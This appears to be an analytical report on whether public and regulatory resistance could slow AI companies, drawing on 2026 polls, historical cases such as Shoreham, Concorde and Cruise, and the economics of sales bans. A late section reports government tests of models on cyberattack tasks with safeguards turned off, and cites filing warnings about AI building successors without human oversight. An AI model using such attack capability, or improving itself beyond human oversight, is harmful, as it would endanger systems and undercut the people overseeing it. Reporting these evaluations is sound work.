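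*To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) found a similar variety of motives. Chappidi and Singh reviewed the literature on why organizations abandon AI systems or decide not to build them, then compared it with real cases and a survey of practitioners. Ethical objections and protest were only two of their six categories. The others were technical difficulties, shortages of money or skills, legal worries, and changes of priority within the organization. A canceled AI project is therefore weak evidence of hostility unless the customer has given its reasons.

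### Voters

Only 1% of voters in a post-election poll by Buchanan's firm, Cygnal, named AI as the issue that drove their vote in November 2026, the lowest figure for any issue listed. But more than half of voters in CBS News exit polls called AI data centers a major factor (CBS News, *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*, 2026).

These results are compatible because a voter can name any number of major factors but only one main reason. Roughly nine in ten voters also called government corruption a major factor (CBS News, 2026), but the economy came first when they had to choose a single issue.

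AI may still have helped the Democrats. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey of 1,000 adults. Among people who opposed a data center in their community, 48% planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. Opposition was still linked to planning to vote Democratic after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. This doesn't show that data centers changed anyone's vote, since some people may have adopted the view of candidates they already liked. The opposition also wasn't mainly a judgment on AI, because 28% of respondents cited the environment and only 13% expressed distrust of AI or the industry.

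The local votes against data centers add little to this national picture, partly because 21 of the successful restrictions were in Ohio (Cato Institute, *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*, 2026).

Political resistance has already changed how OpenAI lobbies. After Congress refused to block state AI laws, the company turned to the states, hoping that favorable laws in a few large ones would become a model for the rest. It did not get its way in Illinois, where, according to Fast Company Middle East, lawmakers passed the country's first bill requiring independent safety audits of large frontier developers.

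The election did not visibly change Anthropic's plans. Its reported purchase and lease obligations rose by $5.5 billion between the day before the vote and a week after it. Anthropic may have negotiated the additional contracts earlier, but it went ahead with them and with its share sale nine days later.

Politicians have unusual freedom when the public dislikes AI companies but does not consider the issue urgent. Respondents to the Cygnal poll put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies as industries that Democrats should crack down on, so a politician who restricts AI would please many voters and anger few. But a politician who later gave in to the companies might also lose few votes, which supports the skeptic's view that governments would not hold out. Large job losses could change this, because they would give people a strong personal reason to vote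 on the issue.

### Whether stigma could drive away talent and money

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, argued in 2023 that moral stigma could slow AI more quickly than formal regulation. His essay, *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI development*, concerns artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most mental work. If the public came to see building it as evil, he expected researchers to leave rather than lose the respect of friends and family. Investors and business partners would withdraw to protect their reputations, and customers would stay away. The stigma would not require legislation and, unlike national laws, could spread across borders.

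Parts of Miller's prediction have happened. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) reports that students have booed mentions of AI at graduation ceremonies and that activists have vandalized Mila, a research institute in Montreal. But the predicted effects on money and customers have not followed, as Anthropic's rapid sales growth and heavily oversubscribed share sale show.

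The evidence on talent is harder to interpret. Axios reports that Meta offered some researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and that 600 OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of stock, an average of $11 million each. Stigma would tend to raise pay because companies would have to compensate people for public disapproval, but competition for a small number of experts would too, and is the simpler explanation here. Either way, these companies have been able to afford the pay, though a developer with less money might not.

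Miller's mechanism may need more time, and hostility toward the people who build AI. Most Americans who worry about AI worry about its consequences, such as lost jobs, and they can do that without despising its builders. Stigma on researchers would probably appear first among the young adults whose opinion of AI is still getting worse, and they are the companies' future recruits. If so, companies would notice the stigma when hiring, years before it affected sales.

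Luccioni and LaCroix think hostility can even help the companies. They argue that "AI" covers many unrelated technologies, and that protesters who treat it as one powerful and dangerous thing repeat a story the companies' own leaders tell. Declaring that a product could destroy civilization also advertises how capable it is. Anthropic's sale fits this account, since investors bought eagerly after reading a prospectus that warned of catastrophe. But the investors may just have liked the company's sales growth, and the paper includes no measurement that would separate the two explanations.

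### Slow adoption without refusal

AI companies could earn less than expected even if nobody objected to AI. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the economy over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. A laboratory may improve a model in months, but someone must then build a reliable product around it, and organizations must change their procedures, train staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. These steps are slowest in fields such as medicine, where errors are dangerous.

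They also warn that counting users exaggerates how much people use AI. In a study they cite, 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but only for between 0.5% and 3.5% of all working hours.

Suppose a developer with $60 billion of annual revenue signs compute commitments on the assumption that revenue will triple to $180 billion. If revenue only doubles because customers reorganize more slowly than expected, the developer falls $60 billion short, even though every customer is satisfied and buying more than last year. Losing a third of its expected business to a boycott would leave the same gap, with the same computing bills to pay.

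So far, Anthropic's growth is evidence against the slow view's forecast of revenue. It is weaker evidence against the view's claim about the wider economy. A few large customers supply a good part of Anthropic's revenue, so its sales could rise very quickly even if most organizations had hardly begun to change.

Customers who object to AI on principle are likely to turn down even a cheap and accurate product, though they might return if the company changed its conduct. Slow adopters are likely to buy more as the product gets cheaper and more reliable, whatever they think of the company. Starbucks and Uber look much more like slow adopters.

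The causes can also mix within one organization. A hospital whose nurses distrust an AI system may extend the trial by a year and attribute the delay to training, and its supplier would know only that the order was smaller. For a developer with fixed bills, slow adoption may be harder to deal with than an official ban, because no official could agree to end it.

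## What happened when earlier technologies were resisted as they scaled up

Opponents have sometimes stopped a product after its maker had spent billions of dollars on it. Comparing such cases requires knowing how much the maker had spent, which power the opponents used, how long they kept up their opposition, and what other income the maker had. It also requires checking whether the opposition was what stopped each product, because several were in commercial trouble before anyone blocked them.

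### Shoreham, the reactor that never opened

In 1965 the Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO), an electric utility in the suburbs of New York City, proposed a nuclear plant at Shoreham that would cost $65 million to $75 million. LILCO later enlarged the design and finished major construction in 1983, ten years behind its first schedule. The final cost was $5.6 billion, including $2 billion of interest and other borrowing costs, according to the New York State Comptroller's *Long Island Power Authority Staff Study* (1996).

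After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania, the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission would not license a plant without a detailed emergency plan. From 1983, Suffolk County and New York's governor refused to help the Long Island Lighting Company write one for its Shoreham nuclear plant. They argued that nobody could evacuate Long Island, which has water on three sides and crowded roads. Neither the county nor the state had a legal veto over reactors, but for several years their refusal worked like one. By 1986 the missing plan was almost the only obstacle to full operation, and the idle plant was costing the company about $30 million a month, according to a state appeals court in *159 A.D.2d 141* (N.Y. App. Div., 1990).

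LILCO made its own position worse in 1985 when it began testing the reactor at low power, which contaminated the plant with radioactivity and made it harder to use for anything else. The managers thought a full license was likely and waiting would only raise costs. Over the next two years, the reactor produced about as much energy as it would have in two days at full power. In April 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union. That July, New York's legislature created an authority that could buy LILCO and close Shoreham.

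The NRC then took away the local veto. In late 1987 it let utilities write their own evacuation plans, assuming that local officials would cooperate in a real emergency. In April 1989 it voted 4 to 0 to license Shoreham at full power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Shoreham Gets OK to Operate at Full Power*. This came too late to save the plant, because the state also controlled LILCO's electricity prices and had refused the company an increase in September 1987. A nuclear industry group took the refusal to mean that LILCO would get no increase if Shoreham opened, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New York Agrees to Scuttle Never-Used Nuclear Plant* (1988). LILCO, which was close to bankruptcy, agreed to sell the plant to the state for $1 in return for price increases of about 5% a year for several years.

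The NRC's new rule removed one of the state's powers over Shoreham, but the state won by using another. AI companies that want federal law to override state law could face the same problem.

LILCO survived because its customers had nowhere else to buy electricity. They were left to pay $4.2 billion of Shoreham's cost over 40 years. In 1994 the plant added $424 to the average household's bills, almost a third of the total. Shareholders bore the other $1.4 billion and went five years without a dividend. An AI developer could not expect a similar rescue, since no regulator can make customers pay for a model they never used.

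Opponents did not cause most of Shoreham's cost overrun. The county stopped cooperating in the year major construction ended, when the plant was already far over budget. LILCO blamed changing federal safety rules, inflation and high interest rates, while state regulators attributed $1.4 billion to the company's mistakes. Earlier opponents did cause some delay. *Showdown at Shoreham* (Davis, 2018) quotes a LILCO brochure complaining that one group won a six-month postponement of the first hearings in 1970 and then dragged them out. But the later resistance is the best explanation for why a finished and licensed plant never opened. There was also a commercial argument for closure. A study for the new state authority found that electricity would cost less with Shoreham closed than with it running, though the authority had a mandate to close the plant, so its study was not neutral.

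Shoreham was also unusual. Utilities canceled more than 100 other American reactors between the start of its construction and 1988, but none had begun test generation. Utilities often gave up because they expected less demand for electricity, couldn't raise the money, or found coal cheaper, according to Power Magazine. In Michigan, for example, Consumers Power had spent $4 billion on its two Midland reactors when it abandoned them in 1986. Aksoy, Böse and colleagues, in *Beyond Aggregate Failure Rates*, cite a failure rate of 45% for American nuclear projects between 1972 and 1982. They argue that this figure hides the economic conditions behind utilities' decisions, and are examining the cancellations reactor by reactor.

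In the meantime, another 47 reactors came online in the late 1970s and 1980s and more than doubled US nuclear generating capacity, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA*. All 47 had won approval before 1977. Resistance and poor economics did much more to stop later plants than those already under way.

### Concorde and the American supersonic airliner

In the 1960s, American and European governments paid to develop airliners that would fly faster than sound. Boeing's American design attracted 122 options, or rights to buy a plane later. Environmental groups campaigned against its noise and pollution, and in March 1971 Congress cut off its funding by 215 votes to 204 in the House and 51 to 46 in the Senate. American Heritage's *A couple of big mistakes in developing our own SST* suggests that the project might have survived if the government had already spent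 more on it and if it had supported more jobs.

The British and French governments had spent about $1.8 billion on Concorde, their supersonic airliner, by early 1973, according to Time's *Pan Am's Concorde Retreat*. Airlines had held 74 options at the peak, but on January 31, 1973, Pan American World Airways gave up its options, and Trans World Airlines followed within minutes. Concorde's makers then had firm orders for nine planes, all from the British and French state airlines. They needed at least 150 sales to break even, so they would have lost money even if airlines had exercised every option.

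The US ban on civil supersonic flight over land took effect on April 27, 1973, twelve weeks after Pan Am decided not to buy Concorde. The Federal Aviation Administration had proposed the rule in 1970, so airlines could anticipate it. But the ban did not affect speeds over the Atlantic, and Pan Am doubted the economics of routes like New York to Paris. Concorde burned two to three times as much fuel per passenger as a Boeing 747. It cost $46 million and had at most 128 seats, or about $359,000 per seat, while a 747 cost $25 million and had 375, or about $67,000 per seat. Pan Am thought it might have to charge up to 20% more than a first-class fare and doubted that enough people would pay that to save three hours.

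Pan Am decided against Concorde months before October 1973, when the jump in oil prices that historians often blame began. Expensive oil later supported that decision. The ban on supersonic flight over land probably did more damage to Concorde's prospects with airlines that wanted to fly it across the United States. Local resistance mattered too, since New York's airport authority kept the plane out of Kennedy airport until late 1977.

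Britain's government couldn't leave the Concorde project even though it knew the project would lose money. Sakade's *Trapped in a Loveless Marriage* uses cabinet papers to show that ministers learned in 1970 that any further spending would be a loss, even on favorable assumptions. But the 1962 treaty with France had no exit clause, and withdrawing could have cost Britain £40 million to £230 million in damages and upset its negotiations to join the European Economic Community. When a new government tried to cancel in 1974, France wanted to build 19 planes instead of the agreed 16, and the two governments agreed to continue with limited production. Sakade concludes that Britain lost more by staying than it would have by paying France to release it from the treaty.

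Concorde flew passengers from 1976 to 2003, with 14 planes in airline service. Its history is some evidence against the claim that a project is most vulnerable once its backers have spent the money. Congress stopped funding a planned American supersonic airliner before one had been built, while the British and French governments protected Concorde partly because they had already committed so much to it. Suppliers that own shares in AI companies may be just as reluctant to write off their investment.

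The ban on civil supersonic flight over land lasted longer than the plane. It put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to fly supersonically, as the Environmental Law Reporter's *FAA Promulgates Strict New Sonic Boom Regulation* (1973) noted. Officials have granted only four special authorizations since, according to DLA Piper's *Proposed FAA rule would allow civil supersonic flight* (2026), which adds that few manufacturers were interested. In July 2026, after a presidential order to repeal the ban, the FAA proposed replacing it with a noise limit. National Law Review's *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights* (2026) explains that the proposal would let planes exceed the speed of sound over land if the pressure of the boom at ground level stayed at or below 0.11 pounds per square foot. The ban cost the industry little in 1973, but by 2026 it had kept supersonic civil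 aircraft off overland routes for 53 years.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

The European Union stopped approving new genetically modified (GM) crops in 1998, although no law required it to. If any member country objected to a crop, the decision went to all of them. In June 1999, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labeling GM products and tracing them through the food supply. The five had 30 of the 87 votes among member governments, and 26 were enough to prevent the required majority. The European Commission could have approved crops when governments were deadlocked, but it didn't.

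The halt ended in May 2004, when the Commission allowed imports of a GM sweet corn made by the Swiss company Syngenta. By then, the EU had adopted the rules that the five governments wanted. The United States, Canada and Argentina had complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the halt had caused undue delay but did not decide whether GM crops were safe. American officials claimed that the halt cost their farmers about $300 million a year in corn exports.

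Seed companies had customers outside Europe. The area planted with GM crops worldwide almost tripled, from about 28 million hectares in 1998 to 81 million in 2004, while Europe approved nothing. Losing Europe made the seed business smaller than its investors had hoped, which is close to what Ball fears for AI companies that lose foreign markets. But it didn't stop the companies from selling or improving their seeds elsewhere.

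Shoppers may have mattered more than governments in Europe's resistance to GM crops. Mad cow disease had damaged Europeans' trust in food regulators, and British supermarkets began removing GM ingredients from their own-brand products in the late 1990s. GM crops at that time mainly helped farmers control weeds and insects, so shoppers gave up almost nothing by avoiding them.

Events after 2004 support this explanation. The EU resumed approving GM crops for import, but in recent years European farmers have grown only one commercially, an insect-resistant corn approved in 1998. Since 2015, EU countries have been free to ban cultivation, and most have done so. Yet Europe's livestock farmers imported GM soybeans for feed throughout the dispute. They had few cheap alternatives, and people who bought the meat rarely knew what the animals had eaten.

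### Cruise and Waymo

Robotaxis are the closest comparison with AI because they are AI products. In August 2023, California allowed General Motors' Cruise and Alphabet's Waymo to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour, even though city officials had objected that the cars got in the way of fire engines.

On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while it tried to pull over. On October 24, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the cars were not safe for the public and the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide two days later.

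General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, and its profitable car business meant it could have kept paying. But in December 2024, almost 14 months after the suspension, it stopped funding the robotaxi service. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, and expected to save more than $1 billion a year.

General Motors' explanation is hard to separate from the effect of the suspension, because the competition got stronger while Cruise was off the road. Waymo was providing 100,000 paid rides a week by August 2024 and 250,000 by April 2025. It operated in the same city, under the same regulators and among some of the same angry residents, who burned one of its cars in February 2024, so general hostility to robotaxis can't explain why only Cruise failed. Cruise lost its permits because of the accident and the company's incomplete account of it, and it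 lost the market to a rival whose investors were willing to wait for returns.

By September 2026, Nevada had approved commercial robotaxi networks for Tesla, Waymo and Uber, according to Senior Executive's *The Real Challenge of Scaling AI Beyond the Pilot* (2026). Losing its permits had ended Cruise's business, but the permit system may have helped the companies that kept theirs, because a state permit gives cautious customers some reassurance.

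Cruise also shows that a rich parent company may not keep funding a delayed product. The large technology firms can afford a long delay to their AI products, but General Motors could afford one at Cruise and still decided that the money would do more good elsewhere.

### Ride-hailing, the contrary case

Uber began offering rides through a phone app in San Francisco in 2010. Within months, city and state regulators ordered it to stop because it was running something like a taxi company without a taxi license. The company removed "Cab" from its name and kept operating. In 2013 California created a new legal category for ride-hailing companies, and many other states later did the same.

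By the time officials tried to limit Uber, it had many satisfied users. In 2015 New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed capping the growth of ride-hailing fleets. Uber added a feature to its app that showed users the long waits it said the cap would cause and asked them to complain to the city. The city dropped the plan that July. When London refused to renew Uber's license in 2017, more than 800,000 people signed a petition in protest. Uber kept operating during its appeal and won a short-term license the next year.

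Resistance to Uber sometimes worked. In 2016, voters in Austin, Texas, kept strict rules on drivers' background checks, although Uber and Lyft had spent more than $8 million to defeat them. Both companies left the city, then returned a year later when the state legislature overrode the local rules. France and Germany stopped Uber's service with unlicensed drivers. New York finally capped app-based cars in 2018, when they far outnumbered the city's yellow cabs. The cap limited further growth but left the existing service in place.

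Besides political skill, a simpler reason for the companies' success was that many riders found the service cheaper and more reliable than taxis, partly because investors were paying for some of each ride. Uber also had little money tied up in any one city because its drivers supplied the cars, so it could leave Austin without abandoning an investment comparable to a power plant.

### The cases compared

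| | Shoreham | Concorde | GM crops in Europe | Cruise | Ride-hailing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Already spent** | Almost $5 billion by 1986 | $1.8 billion by early 1973 | Billions across the industry, mostly for use in several markets | More than $10 billion by December 2024 | Little in any one city |
| **Who resisted** | Residents, county and state | Environmental groups, US officials | Campaigners, shoppers, five governments | City officials and residents, then the state | Taxi companies and city regulators |
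| **Lever** | No help with evacuation plans, then control of prices | Ban on supersonic flight over land, airport access | Votes against approval | Suspension of permits | Orders to stop, caps, refused licenses |
| **Length** | Six years, then permanent closure | Still in force when the FAA proposed to replace it in 2026 | Nearly six years | Almost 14 months, until the owner gave up | Often none; a year in Austin |
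| **Cost of delay** | About $30 million a month | Hard to separate from poor sales | $300 million a year in corn exports, by American estimates | Not known separately | Small for the companies |
| **Fallback** | Customers with no other supplier | Two governments | Farmers on other continents | A profitable parent | Other cities |
| **Rival explanation** | Interest rates, changing rules, mismanagement | Fuel use, price, few seats | Food scares, no benefit to shoppers | High costs, a strong competitor | A cheaper and better service than taxis |
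| **Ending** | Sold for $1 and dismantled | 14 planes in service until 2003 | Imports resumed, little planting | Closed, while Waymo grew | Legal in most places, with limits |

Shoreham and Cruise fit Ball's argument best, since in both cases the company had spent heavily and had no income from the blocked product. Both delays lasted more than a year, whereas the restrictions of June 2026 lasted less than three weeks, so the history is weak evidence about delays that short.

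Officials held out for a long time in these cases, which counts against the expectation that governments will give way. According to *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, regulators are blamed if something they approve goes wrong, but they get little credit if it goes well and are rarely blamed for benefits lost by withholding approval, so they have an incentive to keep waiting. New York's officials gained politically from closing Shoreham, while the cost showed up later on electricity bills. But none of the blocked projects was as important to the stock market or national defense as frontier AI is in 2026.

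### Why famous cases mislead

Lists of blocked technologies make resistance look more powerful than it is. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) argues that a deliberate slowdown in AI is possible, citing technologies such as nuclear power, human cloning, biological weapons and the editing of human embryos' genes. AI Impacts also keeps a list called *Incentivized technologies not pursued*. Such lists can show that restraint is possible, but not how often it happens, because they leave out the technologies that people resisted without success.

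These cases also can't show which features helped resistance succeed. Suppose people seriously resisted 100 technologies and stopped five, four of which depended on a fixed site. If 76 of the 95 surviving technologies also depended on one, the share is 80% in both groups, and fixed sites made no difference, though they would seem to explain success to someone who looked only at the five that were stopped. The five cases in this section are too few to rule out this problem, and four of them were included because resistance was prominent.

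The bias can also make resistance look less effective than it was, because early victories are easy to forget. In the 1960s the utility Consolidated Edison proposed a reactor in Queens, New York, but withdrew its application early after local opposition. Hardly anyone lost money, so the episode is much less famous than Shoreham. Similarly, if investors avoid an AI project because they expect a fight over it, a list of canceled projects won't include it.

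AI may differ too much from these technologies for the comparison to work. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) points out that governments have little history of regulating technologies that could multiply economic output by ten, since few if any have existed. It concludes that regulation might delay AI's economic effects, but finds no compelling reason to expect a delay of several decades. However, a much shorter delay could be enough to frustrate a company with large bills due next year.

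### Which features AI shares

Shoreham's opponents had only one site to oppose. LILCO couldn't move the reactor, and closing it ended all the electricity sales the company had hoped to make from it. AI companies also depend on fixed sites for their computing capacity, which exposes data centers to hold-up. But a company usually has many sites and can run a model at any of them, so a county that shuts one data center does not shut down the product.

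Nobody on Long Island had ever used electricity from the Shoreham nuclear plant at full power, and few Europeans thought they needed GM food, so neither had many users to defend it. Ride-hailing had riders who would write to the mayor. Existing AI models are much more like ride-hailing because they have hundreds of millions of users. An unreleased model is more like Shoreham. Fable 5 was in between, since it was suspended three days after its release.

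AI products also gain users faster than power plants do. A commenter on *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, a post on LessWrong, argues that governments will find AI harder to restrict than nuclear power because a company can train and release a model within a year. The Shoreham nuclear plant was under construction for ten years, during which Long Islanders saw its costs but none of its benefits. Opponents of a new AI model may have only a few weeks to act before its users begin to defend it.

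People had substitutes for the earlier technologies that met resistance. Airlines could buy the 747 instead of supersonic jets, European shoppers could eat ordinary food instead of genetically modified food, and Cruise's passengers could use Waymo or a human driver. Long Island could do without the Shoreham nuclear plant, since the state's energy office later concluded that the area would not need more generating capacity until 2005. If officials blocked a single AI model, customers could similarly use an older one or a competitor's. A ban on all frontier models would leave many customers with no good replacement except paying people to do the work. An individual company, such as Cruise, is therefore an easier target than the whole industry.

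Shoreham, GM crops and Cruise all needed official permission, so their opponents could win by preventing a decision or getting one reversed. Uber began without the permission that regulators said it needed, so regulators had to try to stop it after it was already operating. American AI companies are closer to Uber's position because they can release a model unless officials act to stop them, although the export control letter of June 2026 worked like a sudden permit requirement for one company.

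A law that required approval before release would change this. Officials could then block a model by doing nothing, so the reluctance to take blame that AI Impacts describes would work against the companies. The rule on supersonic flight shows how long such a default can last when few people have a product ready to sell. AI companies would probably not wait 53 years, because they would have products ready and a great deal of money to press for a decision. But LILCO also had a finished product and strong reasons to hurry, and it ran short of money before its license arrived.

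## Whether blocked sales would slow research or move it in-house and abroad

An AI company that is barred from selling a model can still use it, whereas a nuclear reactor without a license is almost useless to its owner. The company's engineers can have the model write code, run experiments and help build the next model. A ban on sales could therefore seriously harm a company without slowing AI research much.

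### The chain from sales to research

Anyone who expects a sales ban to slow AI progress is relying on a chain of four steps:

1. The restriction lowers the company's revenue.
2. Lower revenue leaves the company with less funding.
3. Less funding buys less computing capacity.
4. Less computing capacity slows research.

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) counts a general fall in AI funding as one way to slow AI. After peterhartree (2022) shared the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Miles Brundage, who then worked on policy at OpenAI, objected there that it grouped very different things together. He would define slowing AI as reducing the rate at which the world's best or average AI capabilities improve, whether or not anyone deploys them. Holding back a release might not count under that definition.

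Another commenter, Seo Sanghyeon, replied that holding back releases would reduce funding and so slow development of the best AI, and asked Brundage whether he disagreed because funding would not fall, because research would continue at the same pace with less money, or for some other reason.

Brundage answered that cheaper computing, which drives much of AI progress, depended only partly on sales of the most powerful models. He thought it had come mostly from general advances in chips, from video games, and from less powerful AI systems. Hiring and spending at the top laboratories also depended only partly on selling their best models. Google, for example, got value from its DeepMind laboratory through products such as speech synthesis, and reportedly saw it as a long-term investment that didn't need immediate revenue. He added that developers could show much more restraint without stopping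 deployment altogether.

Brundage warned several times that this could change, and much of it has. AI now accounts for most of the largest technology firms' capital spending, so it funds far more of the progress in chips than it did in 2022. His point about DeepMind still holds for Google, which can pay for research from advertising revenue. It applies much less to Anthropic, which has no business besides AI and has signed contracts it can pay for only if it grows rapidly.

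Each step from sales to research can also have only a small effect on the next. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) measures these effects as elasticities, the percentage change in an output when one input changes by 1%. The overall effect is the product of the elasticities of the steps. Suppose sales supply 40% of a company's funds and investors supply the rest whatever happens to sales. A 10% fall in revenue then cuts funding by 4%. If computing capacity also falls by 4%, and each 1% of lost capacity slows research by 0.5%, research slows by 2%. If investors also cut their funding by 10%, research slows by 5%.

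Grace thinks people who worry about AI often treat any force above zero as unlimited. In this example, someone could wrongly dismiss a 2% slowdown or treat it as a halt.

### Using the model in-house

AI already does a large part of the work at the companies that build it. Fortune (2026) reports Anthropic's claims that Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company adds to its software, and that its engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025. Code is only part of research, and more code doesn't mean proportionally more progress. In September 2026, Anthropic reported on research more directly, saying that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work.

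OpenAI said in the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still choose what to study, and the system needed human help with more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks it did successfully.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides this history into stages. Staff wrote everything by hand until 2023, then copied short snippets from chatbots, then let agents edit whole files. Today's agents can run code and hand hours of work to other agents. In the next stage, "closing the loop", which Anthropic dates "20XX?", agents would build and train new models themselves.

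Zvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as making this stage, "closing the loop", the core business plan, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. But in the amended filing, Anthropic said it did not currently expect to be able to let Claude design new frontier models safely without meaningful human oversight, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. It admitted that it had not always noticed right away when its development sped up. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* adds a warning that models could pass on to their successors flaws that would be "difficult to detect or remediate".

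Using AI in-house would make sales unnecessary for research only if AI could keep speeding up its own improvement without more staff or computing, which Cunningham and colleagues call a self-sustaining acceleration. They estimate that this would require each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests, to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual gain since coding agents appeared is about 9%.

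At 9%, the feedback has about 60% of the strength it would need. In their model, a gain from new staff or machines eventually leads to a further gain 60% as large, then another 36% as large as the original, and so on, for a total of two and a half times the original gain. This series has to start with new staff or machines, so a company that could add neither would keep improving its models, but more and more slowly. As long as the feedback stays below the threshold, strengthening it increases what a company loses when it can't buy more computers, because the company also loses the later gains those computers would have led to.

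The 9% comes from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, and Cunningham and colleagues say there is ample evidence that the true figure has been rising. They don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future, but they point out that it could stall if experiments need more computing than the company has. They cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 was used for experiments and other work that never directly went into a released model.

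### What in-house use could pay for

A sales ban could speed up research at first, because it would free the machines that had been serving customers. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about 15% of its revenue on running its models for customers and 48% on computing and infrastructure in total, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026). If it lost all its customers and gave its researchers the machines that had served them, research would have about 45% more computing. Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing fourfold a year, so this one-time gain equals only a little over three months of growth.

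Anthropic's contracts would bring it more machines after that, for as long as it could pay. Its commitments include $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). In-house use brings in no revenue, so it could help pay the bill only by cutting costs. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends about $22.6 billion a year on everything except computing. Even if Claude eliminated all of that spending, the savings would cover less than a third of the computing bill. A breakthrough that let Anthropic do the same research on half as many machines would not lower the bill much either, because most of the contracts fix what it has to pay.

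The company could also use the restricted model to make other products that a ban on its release might not cover, such as finished software, a drug or a cheaper version of a model already on the market. These might eventually earn a great deal, but a drug takes years to reach patients, and software would have to replace tens of billions of dollars of revenue quickly. Until then, a company without outside customers would depend on its cash. Anthropic's would last about 22 months with no sales, so in-house research could outlast a short ban but not a permanent one.

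### Selling to a few approved customers

Governments and large firms could supply some of the missing income if officials let them buy the restricted model. Anthropic already limits who can buy one of its models by choice. Observer reports that only vetted organizations can use Mythos 5.2, through programs for cybersecurity and biomedical research. But Anthropic also sells Fable to everyone else.

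If approved customers had supplied a fraction *s* of the company's revenue, together they would have to spend 1/*s* times as much as before to replace the rest. Anthropic's five largest customers, for example, supply about a quarter of its revenue. If they were the only ones left, they would have to spend about four times as much.

The table shows what the average approved customer would have to pay each year in two cases. In the first, approved customers replace all of Anthropic's sales, at the third-quarter rate of $67.8 billion a year. In the second, older models stay on sale and approved customers replace only the extra revenue from one new model, assumed to be 20% of current sales.

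| Approved customers | To replace all sales | To replace a 20% gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $678 million | $136 million |
| 1,000 | $68 million | $14 million |
| 11,900 | $5.7 million | $1.1 million |

The last row uses Huxiu's count of just over 11,900 customers worth more than $100,000 to Anthropic. If all of them kept access to a new model, the company could probably recover most of what it lost elsewhere. A hundred customers would be enough only if each valued the new model at well over $100 million a year.

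Some buyers with access to restricted models might spend more. *Fable in Shackles*, a post for investors written during the June suspension, argues that they would pay extra for an advantage over competitors that can't get the models. Huxiu also gives Anthropic's net revenue retention as about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. But they started from small budgets, and it would be much harder to multiply a budget of $1 billion by nine. Some large buyers may also resell the model inside their own products, and a ban on wider use would reduce how much of it they need.

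Sales to approved customers are therefore a reasonable substitute for the income from one delayed model, but a poor substitute for the worldwide market the companies are building for. Approved customers would also have a reason to support the restriction, since it keeps the model from their competitors.

### Foreign and open-weight models

Customers who can't buy an American model may buy a foreign one or run an open-weight model, which anyone can download. In *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI*, the security expert Schneier (2026) estimated in June that other leading models were at most a few months behind Fable 5 and open ones less than a year behind. Better software around a model can also close part of the gap. Schneier says a Prague company reproduced Anthropic's few verifiable cybersecurity results with a much smaller model and more sophisticated ordinary software around it. He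 concludes that a ban can only delay the problem briefly.

Tests of Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, show that the gap depends on the task. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, report results from the British and American governments' AI testing bodies:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Taking full control of a program through a known flaw, 41 tasks | 0 | 20 on average |
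| Average progress through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Full attacks completed, out of ten | 1 | 6 or 7 for the strongest |

The testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get these results from those models. Kimi K3 may be good enough for a bank that wants help with paperwork, but a customer who wanted Mythos 5 to defend computer systems would have no equal replacement.

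The gap could also widen. *Fable in Shackles* expects Chinese developers to keep their best models private as they come under pressure to earn money, and notes that Alibaba has started to. If American companies sell their best models only to vetted customers, foreign developers will also find it harder to train on those models' answers. A reader commented on the post that Chinese companies can't buy the large linked systems of chips that run the biggest models. The commenter put Chinese models at about 1 trillion parameters and said the newest American systems could run models of 20 to 25 trillion. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, has since reached 2.8 trillion.

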